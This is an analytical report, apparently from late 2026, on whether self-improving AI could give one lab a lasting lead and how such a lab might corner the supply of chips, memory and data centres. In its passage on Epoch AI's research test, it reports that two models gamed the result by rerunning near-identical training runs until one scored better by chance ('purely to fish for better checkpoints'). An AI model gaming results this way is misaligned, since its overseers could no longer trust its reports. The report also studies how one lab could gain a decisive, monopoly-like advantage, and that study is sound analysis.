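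The label "Eliezer plan" is misleading as a description of what Yudkowsky wants. It refers to a company building self-improving AI and keeping it, which Yudkowsky expects would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues list "race ahead while slowing opponents" among the strategies other people have proposed, citing a 2024 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei as one example, and they reject it. They also share Altman's objection, warning that even if a private company aligned a superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it.

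MIRI's draft would also keep the GPUs under guard, which is milder than the name "Eliezer plan" suggests. Scher and colleagues considered whether keeping the chips was too risky, since a country that broke the agreement could start training at once. Dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them might delay such a country by a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

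A search of news coverage found no reply to Altman's remark from Yudkowsky or MIRI, although either may have replied on social media. The anniversary post appeared about a month before the talk. The closest thing to a reply is the disclaimer Yudkowsky added to the 2021 transcript almost five years before Altman spoke.

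## Could AI that improves itself give one lab a lasting lead?

Self-improving AI could turn a lead of a few months into a very large advantage, but the advantage would probably be temporary unless the lab used it to hold its rivals back. Its size would depend on whether each improvement in AI sped up the next. Researchers disagree about whether it would, and the evidence from 2026 fits more than one answer.

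### The feedback loop

Better software lets a lab get more from the chips it already owns. If researchers find a training method that reaches the same performance with half the computation, software efficiency has doubled. People have made most of these discoveries so far. Once AI can do the research by itself, each efficiency gain also improves the lab's ability to do research, because it can run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same hardware. Those AI researchers then find further gains, which improve the lab's research ability again.

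But good ideas get harder to find. Forecasters weigh the two effects using a number called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Cumulative effort counts all the work to date, so a field that has used 1,000 researcher-years needs another 1,000 to double it. If r is 2, the second 1,000 makes the software four times as efficient, but if r is 0.5, only about 1.4 times.

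Researchers must multiply their cumulative effort by 2^(1/r) to double software efficiency. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the same hardware does research twice as fast after each doubling, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. The table applies this to a lab whose first doubling takes six months.

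| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | Speeds up quickly |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | Speeds up slowly |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | Steady |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | Slows down |

When r is above 1, progress speeds up with each doubling, which people in the field call a software intelligence explosion. With r = 2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in about 20 months, which is impossible because there must be some limit to what software can get out of a given set of chips. The formula describes progress before that limit starts to matter, and nobody knows how long that period would last.

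### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose one lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If software efficiency doubles every six months, the lead is half a doubling, and the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient, a difference customers might hardly notice. If efficiency doubles every two weeks, the same lead is about six doublings, and the leader's software is about 64 times as efficient. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". In the fast case, a lab might conceivably gain such an advantage without ever being more than three months ahead.

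The rival would still be only three months behind, however. If it followed the same path, it would reach each level of capability three months after the leader did. If the leader became able to stop the rival, it would have to do so within three months, before the rival reached the same level. If r were below 1, the gap in capability would shrink. Once capability took 24 months to double, a three-month lead would make the leader about 9% more capable.

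Hardware can also cancel a software lead. In the steady case (r = 1), if the leader doubles its efficiency every six months, a rival that started three months behind but had twice as many chips would double its own every three months and catch up in three months. This gives a lab a reason to target its rivals' chips even if its own AI is better.

### Estimates of r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, is the main attempt to work out whether r exceeds 1. Forethought is a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. They concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress considerably.

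Davidson and Tom Houlden then wrote *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They started from data on computer vision, software that recognises images, where training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. After adjusting for gains that this figure leaves out and for the difficulty of working with fixed hardware, they used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. The range includes both a rapid explosion and a loop that dies away.

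Even with an r of 1.2, a lab starting from six-month doublings would need more than four years to reach two-week ones. Davidson and Houlden therefore also allow for a jump in speed when AI takes over the research. If automation immediately made research eight times as fast, six-month doublings would become three-week doublings, and r would determine whether that pace held. So the size of a lead depends at least as much on the initial jump as on r.

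They estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion compresses more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. At the three-year pace, a three-month lead would equal about nine months of progress at recent rates. That is a serious commercial advantage, but OpenAI's rivals have survived gaps of roughly that size before. At the ten-year pace, the same lead would equal two and a half years of progress.

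### Will research run short of compute?

AI research takes experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use chips. A lab could have a million AI systems doing research and still have to wait for its training runs to finish. If chips limit research in this way, software progress would soon stop speeding up without more hardware, and the lab's lead would depend on how much hardware it had.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Here the inputs are research compute and thinking, whether by people or AI. More thinking can make up for a shortage of compute if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually caps output. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a version of the objection from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch acknowledges that nobody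 has a good estimate of σ for AI research, and uses one from American manufacturing, where σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. If σ were the same for AI research, and compute and thinking started out equally important, even unlimited thinking without more compute could make research only about five times as fast.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each lab's mix of staff and compute shifted as the relative cost of the two changed. Their two methods gave opposite answers.

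The baseline estimate used raw research compute and put σ at about 2.6. Compute had become much cheaper relative to salaries, and labs had responded by using far more of it per researcher, as one would expect if the two could substitute for each other. The second estimate used the number of experiments a lab could afford at close to the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so fast that each such experiment kept getting more expensive, and this put σ at roughly zero. Under the baseline estimate, AI researchers could keep making progress on fixed hardware, but under the second, adding more of them would achieve almost nothing.

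The choice between the two depends on whether results from small experiments still hold in the largest models. If they do, a huge AI workforce could learn what it needed from small tests. If important effects appear only at full size, the workforce would have to wait for time on the big machines. Labs probably know a good deal about this from experience, but they publish little of it. The data also come from four companies in years when people did nearly all the research. Whitfill has added that σ may change over time, in which case an explosion could start and then die out.

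The choice can determine whether r is above or below 1. According to an automatically generated summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, one rough set of figures puts growth at 1.1 for software efficiency, 0.85 for research labour and 1.3 for research compute. If all the progress is attributed to labour, r is about 1.3. If two-thirds is attributed to compute, and compute stops growing, the effective r falls to about 0.3. In that case, if the first doubling took six months, the second would take more than two years.

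The pessimistic figures are open to two good objections. Better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need, so a lab with fixed hardware could run more of them each year. And a formula fitted to small changes may fail for enormous ones. Applied in reverse, the manufacturing formula implies that a lab with today's staff and a single abacus could never have gained more than a few-fold from any amount of modern computing power, which is absurd. This shows that the formula is unreliable at extremes, but not that compute will never run short. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* uses a different formula but has a similar problem, because nobody can yet measure the formula's most important quantity and there is no historical parallel. Experiments that deliberately vary compute budgets would help more than further arguments about old data.

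### How much AI research AI did in 2026

By late 2026, AI was doing a large share of the work at the leading labs, though people still directed most of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the company's use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of research tasks that agents finished without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to hand over.

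*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models for users. These failures limit the feedback loop because people still have to do that work at human speed. If AI made four-fifths of research instantaneous and people did the rest as before, research overall would go only five times as fast.

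OpenAI's researchers also criticised the agents' judgement about what to investigate. In interviews, they said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, came from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI reported that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings.

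Figures on activity tend to make AI look better than it is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on the length of task their AI could finish 80% of the time. The forecast lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Forecasts of an imminent intelligence explosion that rest only on benchmarks therefore deserve some suspicion.

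In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of whether AI could do a research project from beginning to end. Epoch asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. Epoch compared the results with a recent method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

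Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch accounted for how much the method slowed training. Sol also seems to have copied techniques it already knew. Fable's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, which Fable described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A lab that relied on such models would have to check everything they reported, which would use up much of the time they saved.

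Newer models released while Epoch was finishing the study probably had the human method in their training data, but they still did not match it, so carrying out a known idea was also hard for them. The test covers only one invention, with a budget that is small for a frontier lab. It is still the most direct evidence that the models Epoch tested could not yet run the self-improvement loop alone.

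### METR's estimate for Anthropic

AI can speed up research even when people still do some of the work. The best evidence that it already has comes from the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use.

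They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, an index combining many benchmarks, had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

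Readers cannot check the attribution to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. A new technique can also produce a burst of progress by itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on Epoch's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR's comparison period starts around then, so Anthropic's doubling seems to come on top of that speedup.

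*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that doubling overall progress would require a much larger boost to the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. Only the algorithms sped up, so they would have had to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, labour would have to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also run out sooner when researchers work faster, which brings Cotra's estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

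Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold boost very unlikely when Anthropic suggested one earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

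In the dispute about compute, METR's estimate counts against a σ close to zero, because extra AI labour could then hardly have sped anything up. But it doesn't rule out the manufacturing figure of 0.7. With that elasticity and the equal weights used above, improving algorithms 2.5 times as fast would take about twelve times the labour, close to what Anthropic's staff report. The research could therefore be speeding up now and still reach a ceiling later. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

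A doubled pace also does not imply that r is above 1. AI could speed up research once, as better laboratory equipment might, and diminishing returns could then slow it again. The formula assumes fixed hardware, but Anthropic kept adding chips. Measuring r would require checking whether the pace kept rising after removing the effect of new hardware. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

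Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale to warn investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The company's safety policy defines this as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra believes Anthropic has already met that definition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed an earlier warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

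Several forecasters responded by bringing their dates forward. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, now treats an intelligence explosion in 2027 as a baseline, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #194* (2026). Mowshowitz takes the possibility seriously but thinks some people have overreacted, and he advises readers to be prepared for things to look mostly normal when 2029 arrives.

### How leads wear away

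A lab that got ahead would find it hard to keep its advantage. Its rivals could copy its models, learn its methods, hire its staff or make the same discoveries on their own.

A developer can copy a model without access to its code. In distillation, it trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it can collect those outputs by posing as an ordinary customer. In early November, Mowshowitz's *AI #193* named Astra as the new favourite target of "massive fraudulent distillation". A copy made this way usually falls short of the original, and its maker can't overtake the leader by imitation alone. But distillation can close much of the gap for far less money than the leader spent creating it.

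The leading lab could prevent rivals from learning from its best models' outputs by keeping those models for its own use. Labs already do this for a time, and Anthropic's acceleration shows up clearly only when the data include models it has not released. But a lab following the "Eliezer plan" also needs a great deal of money, and the obvious way to earn it is to sell access to its best AI, which could let rivals learn from the outputs. To withhold access, it would need another source of income.

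A lab's methods can leak even if its models stay secure. Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests a few facts about how it trains models would be useful to rivals. But the models in Epoch's test struggled to make a published method work, which is some reason to think a leaked idea would be less useful than it sounds. A skilled human team would do better. A rival that stole the leader's model would get the automated researcher along with the ideas, though it would still need enough chips to run many copies.

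People also carry knowledge between labs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Both companies are based in California, which mostly refuses to enforce contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor. Automating research could reduce this movement of knowledge, because a lab would need fewer people who understood all of its research, but a competitor would gain more by hiring any one of them.

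Rivals may catch up without a leak. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and four months later DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model with a published method. Labs read the same papers, buy similar chips and face the same problems, so they often arrive at similar solutions. The 2026 figures suggest this applies to automated research too, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reported steep rises within a few months of each other.

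These delays protect the leading lab more when AI improves faster. A rival that takes four months to get a copied method working is less than one doubling behind if efficiency doubles every six months, but eight doublings behind if it doubles every two weeks. A fast explosion would therefore weaken most of the forces that have kept the race close. Theft of the current model would be an exception, because the thief would catch up immediately.

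Even a fast intelligence explosion would end, either when the software reached its limits or when the lab ran short of compute for experiments. The leading lab would reach that point first and slow down, and its rivals could then start to catch up. Any lasting advantage would have to come from something the lab had secured while it was ahead, such as control of the chip supply.

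## How could a rich lab cut its rivals off from GPUs?

A rich enough lab could keep most new GPUs from its rivals by reserving the chips, or the scarce parts inside them, years in advance. Taking away chips that rivals already use would be much harder. Either would cost far more than any lab earns today, so the "Eliezer plan" depends on self-improving AI bringing in much more money, or on investors believing it will.

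### Where the supply chain is narrow

Several companies work on an AI chip before a lab can use it. Companies such as Nvidia design the circuits. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the logic, which does the calculating, on silicon discs called wafers. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds data and feeds it to the logic at high speed. TSMC then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin wiring layer, a step called advanced packaging. Finally, cloud companies install the chips in data centres, which need very large power connections.

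A buyer can most easily lock rivals out of parts that have few suppliers and few other uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates what share of the world's supply of each part goes to the four leading American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon).

| Stage | Main suppliers | Share the four designers took in 2025 | Could one buyer lock others out? |
|---|---|---|---|
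| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Does not apply | Only partly, because a rival can switch to another designer |
| Advanced logic | TSMC | About 11% | Not easily, because rivals can outbid phone and PC makers for wafers |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Roughly 80–85% by the end of the year | Yes, through a single supplier |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all in the second half of the year | Yes, if all three makers agree |
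| Data centres and power | Many developers and utilities | Does not apply | Only site by site |

The bottleneck in GPU production changes from year to year. Packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC added capacity. Memory then ran short, and Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027. Logic may be next, because Nvidia's new Rubin chips need a more advanced manufacturing process, and AI will take up a larger share of that process's capacity. A lab that had cornered packaging in 2024 would have had a much weaker hold on its rivals a year later.

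Buying up one component would cost less than buying up finished chips. The four designers spent about $52 billion on components in all of 2025, while Nvidia's data-centre sales were about $51 billion in a single quarter that autumn. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of component costs by the end of the year. A lab that bought all the HBM could therefore stop production of almost everyone else's AI chips while paying for only one component. But it would have to persuade three memory makers to abandon their biggest customers, and the price would rise as soon as they understood what it was doing.

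Electricity is a weaker point of control. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute? An Anthropic case study* (2026) describes sites that already have a large grid connection, permits and a builder as the scarce resource. Anthropic's partner Fluidstack has arranged 1.43 gigawatts across five such sites with several developers. A lab that bought up ready sites could delay rivals who had chips but nowhere to run them, though it could hardly buy every suitable site in the world.

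### Who has the compute now

A few large technology companies own most of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent from them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of Google's share comes from TPUs, the chips it designs itself.

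The use of AI chips is less concentrated than their ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts different chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. Its central estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's superintelligence lab and 0.62 million for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. The figure for DeepMind could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

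By then manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of working compute at 10% to 15%, and the five labs' combined share at probably under half. The remaining compute goes to video recommendations, advertising, smaller companies' models and many other uses.

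Google may therefore be better able than OpenAI or Anthropic to deny compute to others. It has the most chips, does not depend on Nvidia for most of them, and is one of Anthropic's main suppliers. It still needs packaging from TSMC and memory from the same three companies.

### Reserving new chips

The simplest method is to pay more than anyone else. A lab whose software gets ten times as much useful work out of each chip can afford a price at which its rivals would lose money. Ordinary competition has already pushed prices up. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. But higher prices would drive out universities and start-ups long before Google, which could pay for chips out of its advertising profits.

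A lab could also sign contracts for several years of output and pay part of the price in advance. This gives suppliers the confidence to build new factories and leaves little for rivals who try to buy later. Nvidia already does this. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), its supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, gives a total of $540 billion including its commitments to customers. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* put the commitments for memory alone at $160 billion. Nvidia also has agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for substrates, the boards on which finished chips sit.

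A lab that became rich next year would therefore be behind Nvidia in the queue. It could buy finished chips from Nvidia, wait for Nvidia's contracts to run out, or pay suppliers to build more capacity. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the machines that print the finest circuits. But new factories also have a drawback for a lab that wants to deprive its rivals of chips, because they keep producing after the lab's contract ends and others can then buy the output.

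Under an exclusive contract, a supplier would promise not to serve the lab's rivals. The lab would not have to buy the supplier's whole output, but it would have to compensate it for the lost business. For packaging, a contract with TSMC could be enough, since TSMC does most of it. For memory, the lab would need contracts with all three makers, because rivals would turn to any maker that had not signed, and the last to sign could demand almost any terms. An exclusive deal with Nvidia would send rivals to other designers. Anthropic has already agreed to buy up to 2 GW of AMD's best GPUs, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, and AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Exclusive contracts would also be the easiest method for competition authorities to recognise.

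Buying a supplier would give the lab similar control without a contract to renew. A lab could realistically buy a small supplier. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counts the chip start-up Groq as an acquisition by Nvidia. But TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are the three most valuable companies in Asia apart from state-owned firms. A lab rich enough to buy one of them could probably get what it wanted more cheaply by contract.

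### Getting hold of installed chips

To get the chips already running in a rival's data centre, a lab would have to buy the company that owns them, take over the lease or buy the rival.

Cloud providers are an obvious target because OpenAI and Anthropic rent so much of their compute. A lab that bought a provider could refuse to renew a competitor's lease, but it would usually have to honour the existing one, which could have years left to run. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has leased more than 1 GW of TPU systems for five years. At Lake Mariner, one of the sites meant for Anthropic, Fluidstack's lease runs for ten years, with options for ten more.

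A lab can also rent chips that a competitor would otherwise use. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 amounts to roughly half the compute xAI was using at the end of 2025. But xAI was planning a large expansion of Colossus 2 when it agreed to the deal, and it can spend the rent on more chips. A rival that rents out its chips can therefore end up with more compute than before, unless the lab renting them also controls the supply of new chips.

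A rich lab could buy the rivals themselves and get their chips, leases, models and staff. This would work best against independent companies, if their owners agreed to sell. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab would be harder to buy because their parent companies regard AI as central to their business and do not need the money. Each purchase would make the next more expensive, because the remaining rivals would know how much the buyer needed them.

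### What share a buyer could reach

Some arithmetic shows how far control of new chips would take a lab. Call the world's present stock of compute 1 and the lab's share of it s. After the stock has doubled k times it is 2^k, so 2^k − 1 of it is new. If the lab takes a fraction f of everything new and keeps what it had, its share becomes

(s + f(2^k − 1)) / 2^k.

The table starts from s = 15%, the top of Epoch's range for OpenAI. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, three doublings would take about 21 months.

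| Fraction of new chips the lab takes | Share after 7 months | After 14 months | After 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 26% | 28% |
| 60% | 38% | 49% | 54% |
| 100% | 58% | 79% | 89% |

If the lab takes every new chip for 21 months, it ends up with more than eight times as much compute as everyone else combined. If it takes only 60% of them over the same period, it ends up with a narrow majority, and the rest of the world has more than four times as much compute as when the buying began. The lab's share of the world's compute can never exceed its share of new chips, so a lab that wants 90% of the world's compute has to take more than 90% of new chips for about two years.

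Even when f is 100%, buying chips only stops the rivals from adding more and doesn't destroy the ones they already have. If AI can improve itself on fixed hardware, the lab would have slowed its rivals, but one of them could still build superintelligence too.

The formula doesn't account for chips going out of use, either because they fail or because they become too expensive to run compared with newer models. These losses help the lab, since its rivals could not replace their chips. If every original chip had gone out of use, the lab's share would be f.

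Rising prices would make it harder for the lab to buy up new chips. It can get the first 30% by outbidding customers who do not value them much, but to get the last 10% it would have to outbid the customers who value them most. High prices also encourage manufacturers to make more chips, and the lab would then have to buy the extra ones.

The formula also treats everyone else as one block. A rival could rent chips from other users. At the end of 2025, the equivalent of roughly 10 million H100s was running outside the five leading labs, more than eight times what Anthropic had. Even if the supply of new chips stopped, a well-funded lab could still expand for a while by outbidding companies that use their GPUs to choose ads.

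Compute may become more concentrated even if nobody is trying to shut others out. In one of Epoch's illustrations, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and grow a third faster than the world as a whole, which gives them about 80% within five years. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects this sooner. He forecasts that the two companies will take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027 and control most usable compute by 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. Chips would then be much scarcer for rivals, but two companies that compete with each other would control most of the supply. The "Eliezer plan" would require one of them to take the other's supply as well.

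### What it would cost

Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about 93% of its $115.8 billion revenue. No single kind of customer dominates these sales, as the largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion and smaller cloud companies and other businesses bought the remaining $47.5 billion.

At that rate, Nvidia's data-centre sales are about $430 billion a year, so buying 60% of its output would cost a lab about $260 billion a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion. Anthropic would need four times its revenue to buy that share, and OpenAI more than six times. Both would also have to pay for salaries and electricity.

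The labs' present spending is much smaller. Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion over the whole year. The money goes mostly to rent, which gives the labs the use of more chips than they could buy for the same amount, but the owner can rent those chips to someone else afterwards.

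Nvidia's sales also understate the cost, because Google and Amazon design their own chips and every chip needs a building and power. Epoch AI expected total capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that 1 GW of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. Patel expects the world to add about 50 GW in 2027. If both are right, 60% of that year's new capacity could cost as much as $1.5 trillion.

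The lab's rival bidders have limits too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June projection that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They could still borrow, but they could not easily double their bids, so a lab with a vast new source of income might outbid them sooner than you would expect from their size.

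Growth at recent rates would not produce that income quickly. If Anthropic's revenue tripled every year while Nvidia's data-centre sales doubled, Anthropic's revenue would take between four and five years to overtake those sales. Self-improving AI would have to raise a lab's income much faster, and everyone else could see this coming and order their own GPUs.

Investors could supply the money earlier. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders have since put up nearly that much in two deals. In the larger one, investors lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic, whose lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which helps to make the TPUs, backs $30 billion of the debt in case Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of the debt Broadcom backs and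 8.5% on the remainder, which ranks behind the rest for repayment.

Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the labs' growth. Financing an attempt to corner the market would be harder. Nearly $50 billion is only about an eighth of Nvidia's annual data-centre sales at the current rate, and some of it pays for buildings. Broadcom and Google help because they profit from selling more TPUs, and Google owns one of the labs that Anthropic would have to shut out. The chips would also be poor security, because their price would collapse if the plan failed and the lenders had to sell the hoard.

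### OpenAI's memory agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix

OpenAI has itself tried to reserve a large part of the supply of one component. In October 2025 Altman signed letters of intent in Seoul with Samsung and SK Hynix for DRAM, the type of memory found in almost every computer and the basis of HBM. OpenAI wanted the memory for Stargate, its data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. The Taiwanese technology newspaper DigiTimes reported that OpenAI asked for as many as 900,000 wafers a month and that both chipmakers confirmed the figure. The number caused a stir because it could amount to 40% of global DRAM output, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI's Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output*.

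The figure was an upper limit on future demand. Contrary Research quoted a South Korean presidential adviser as saying OpenAI was "seeking to order" that many. IEEE ComSoc, the communications engineers' society, reported an estimate that the agreements would be worth more than 100 trillion won ($71.3 billion) over four years, or about $18 billion a year. The four big American chip designers spent more than that on HBM alone in 2025, so $18 billion looks low for 40% of the world's DRAM. The estimate probably assumed that deliveries would increase slowly.

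The letters did not oblige OpenAI to buy any wafers or the chipmakers to deliver them, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*. Contract prices for DRAM still surged afterwards. In December Micron, the third large memory maker, closed Crucial, its 29-year-old consumer memory brand.

The Deep Dive presents both as consequences of the agreements, but they also had other causes. Epoch's figures show AI chip designers taking a much larger share of HBM from the first quarter of 2025, months before Altman's trip. Large orders from Nvidia and others would have pushed prices up anyway. The agreements may still have made things worse by convincing other buyers that they had to secure memory immediately.

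The rival labs do not seem to have run short of memory, since Nvidia's data-centre sales more than doubled over the following year and each of its AI chips needs HBM. The damage was mostly to people buying memory for ordinary computers, who had less money to bid with. A lab that wanted to cut Google off from memory would need binding contracts with all three makers, and it would probably make phones and laptops much more expensive before it affected Google much.

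### Could one company outgrow everyone else?

If self-improving AI made a lab rich enough, the prices in this section would stop mattering. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines how rich an AI leader could become. The piece is mostly about countries but ends with a short discussion of a single company. Davidson calls it speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

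Economies normally grow at a fairly steady percentage rate, so a country with eight times another's output stays eight times as large if both grow equally fast. Davidson thinks advanced AI could change this. People can't quickly turn output into more workers, but a company can spend its income on AI and robots that produce more income. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger, and whoever started with the largest economy would pull further ahead.

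Trade weakens the argument. If all the other countries trade with each other, they form a single economy, which grows faster than the leader's if it is larger. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave the rest behind. Copying also weakens the argument, because followers can adopt inventions without having to develop them. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology to itself.

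Davidson describes two steps for a company, the first of which is to turn a temporary lead in automated research into a monopoly on frontier AI. One way to do this is the purchase version of the "Eliezer plan", in which the company buys the great majority of AI compute. It could afford to do so either because its superior demonstrations attract more investment or because its better algorithms earn more from each chip. He also mentions lobbying for favourable regulation and sabotaging competitors. He thinks such a monopoly might last for months or years, during which the company would supply nearly all the world's effective brainpower.

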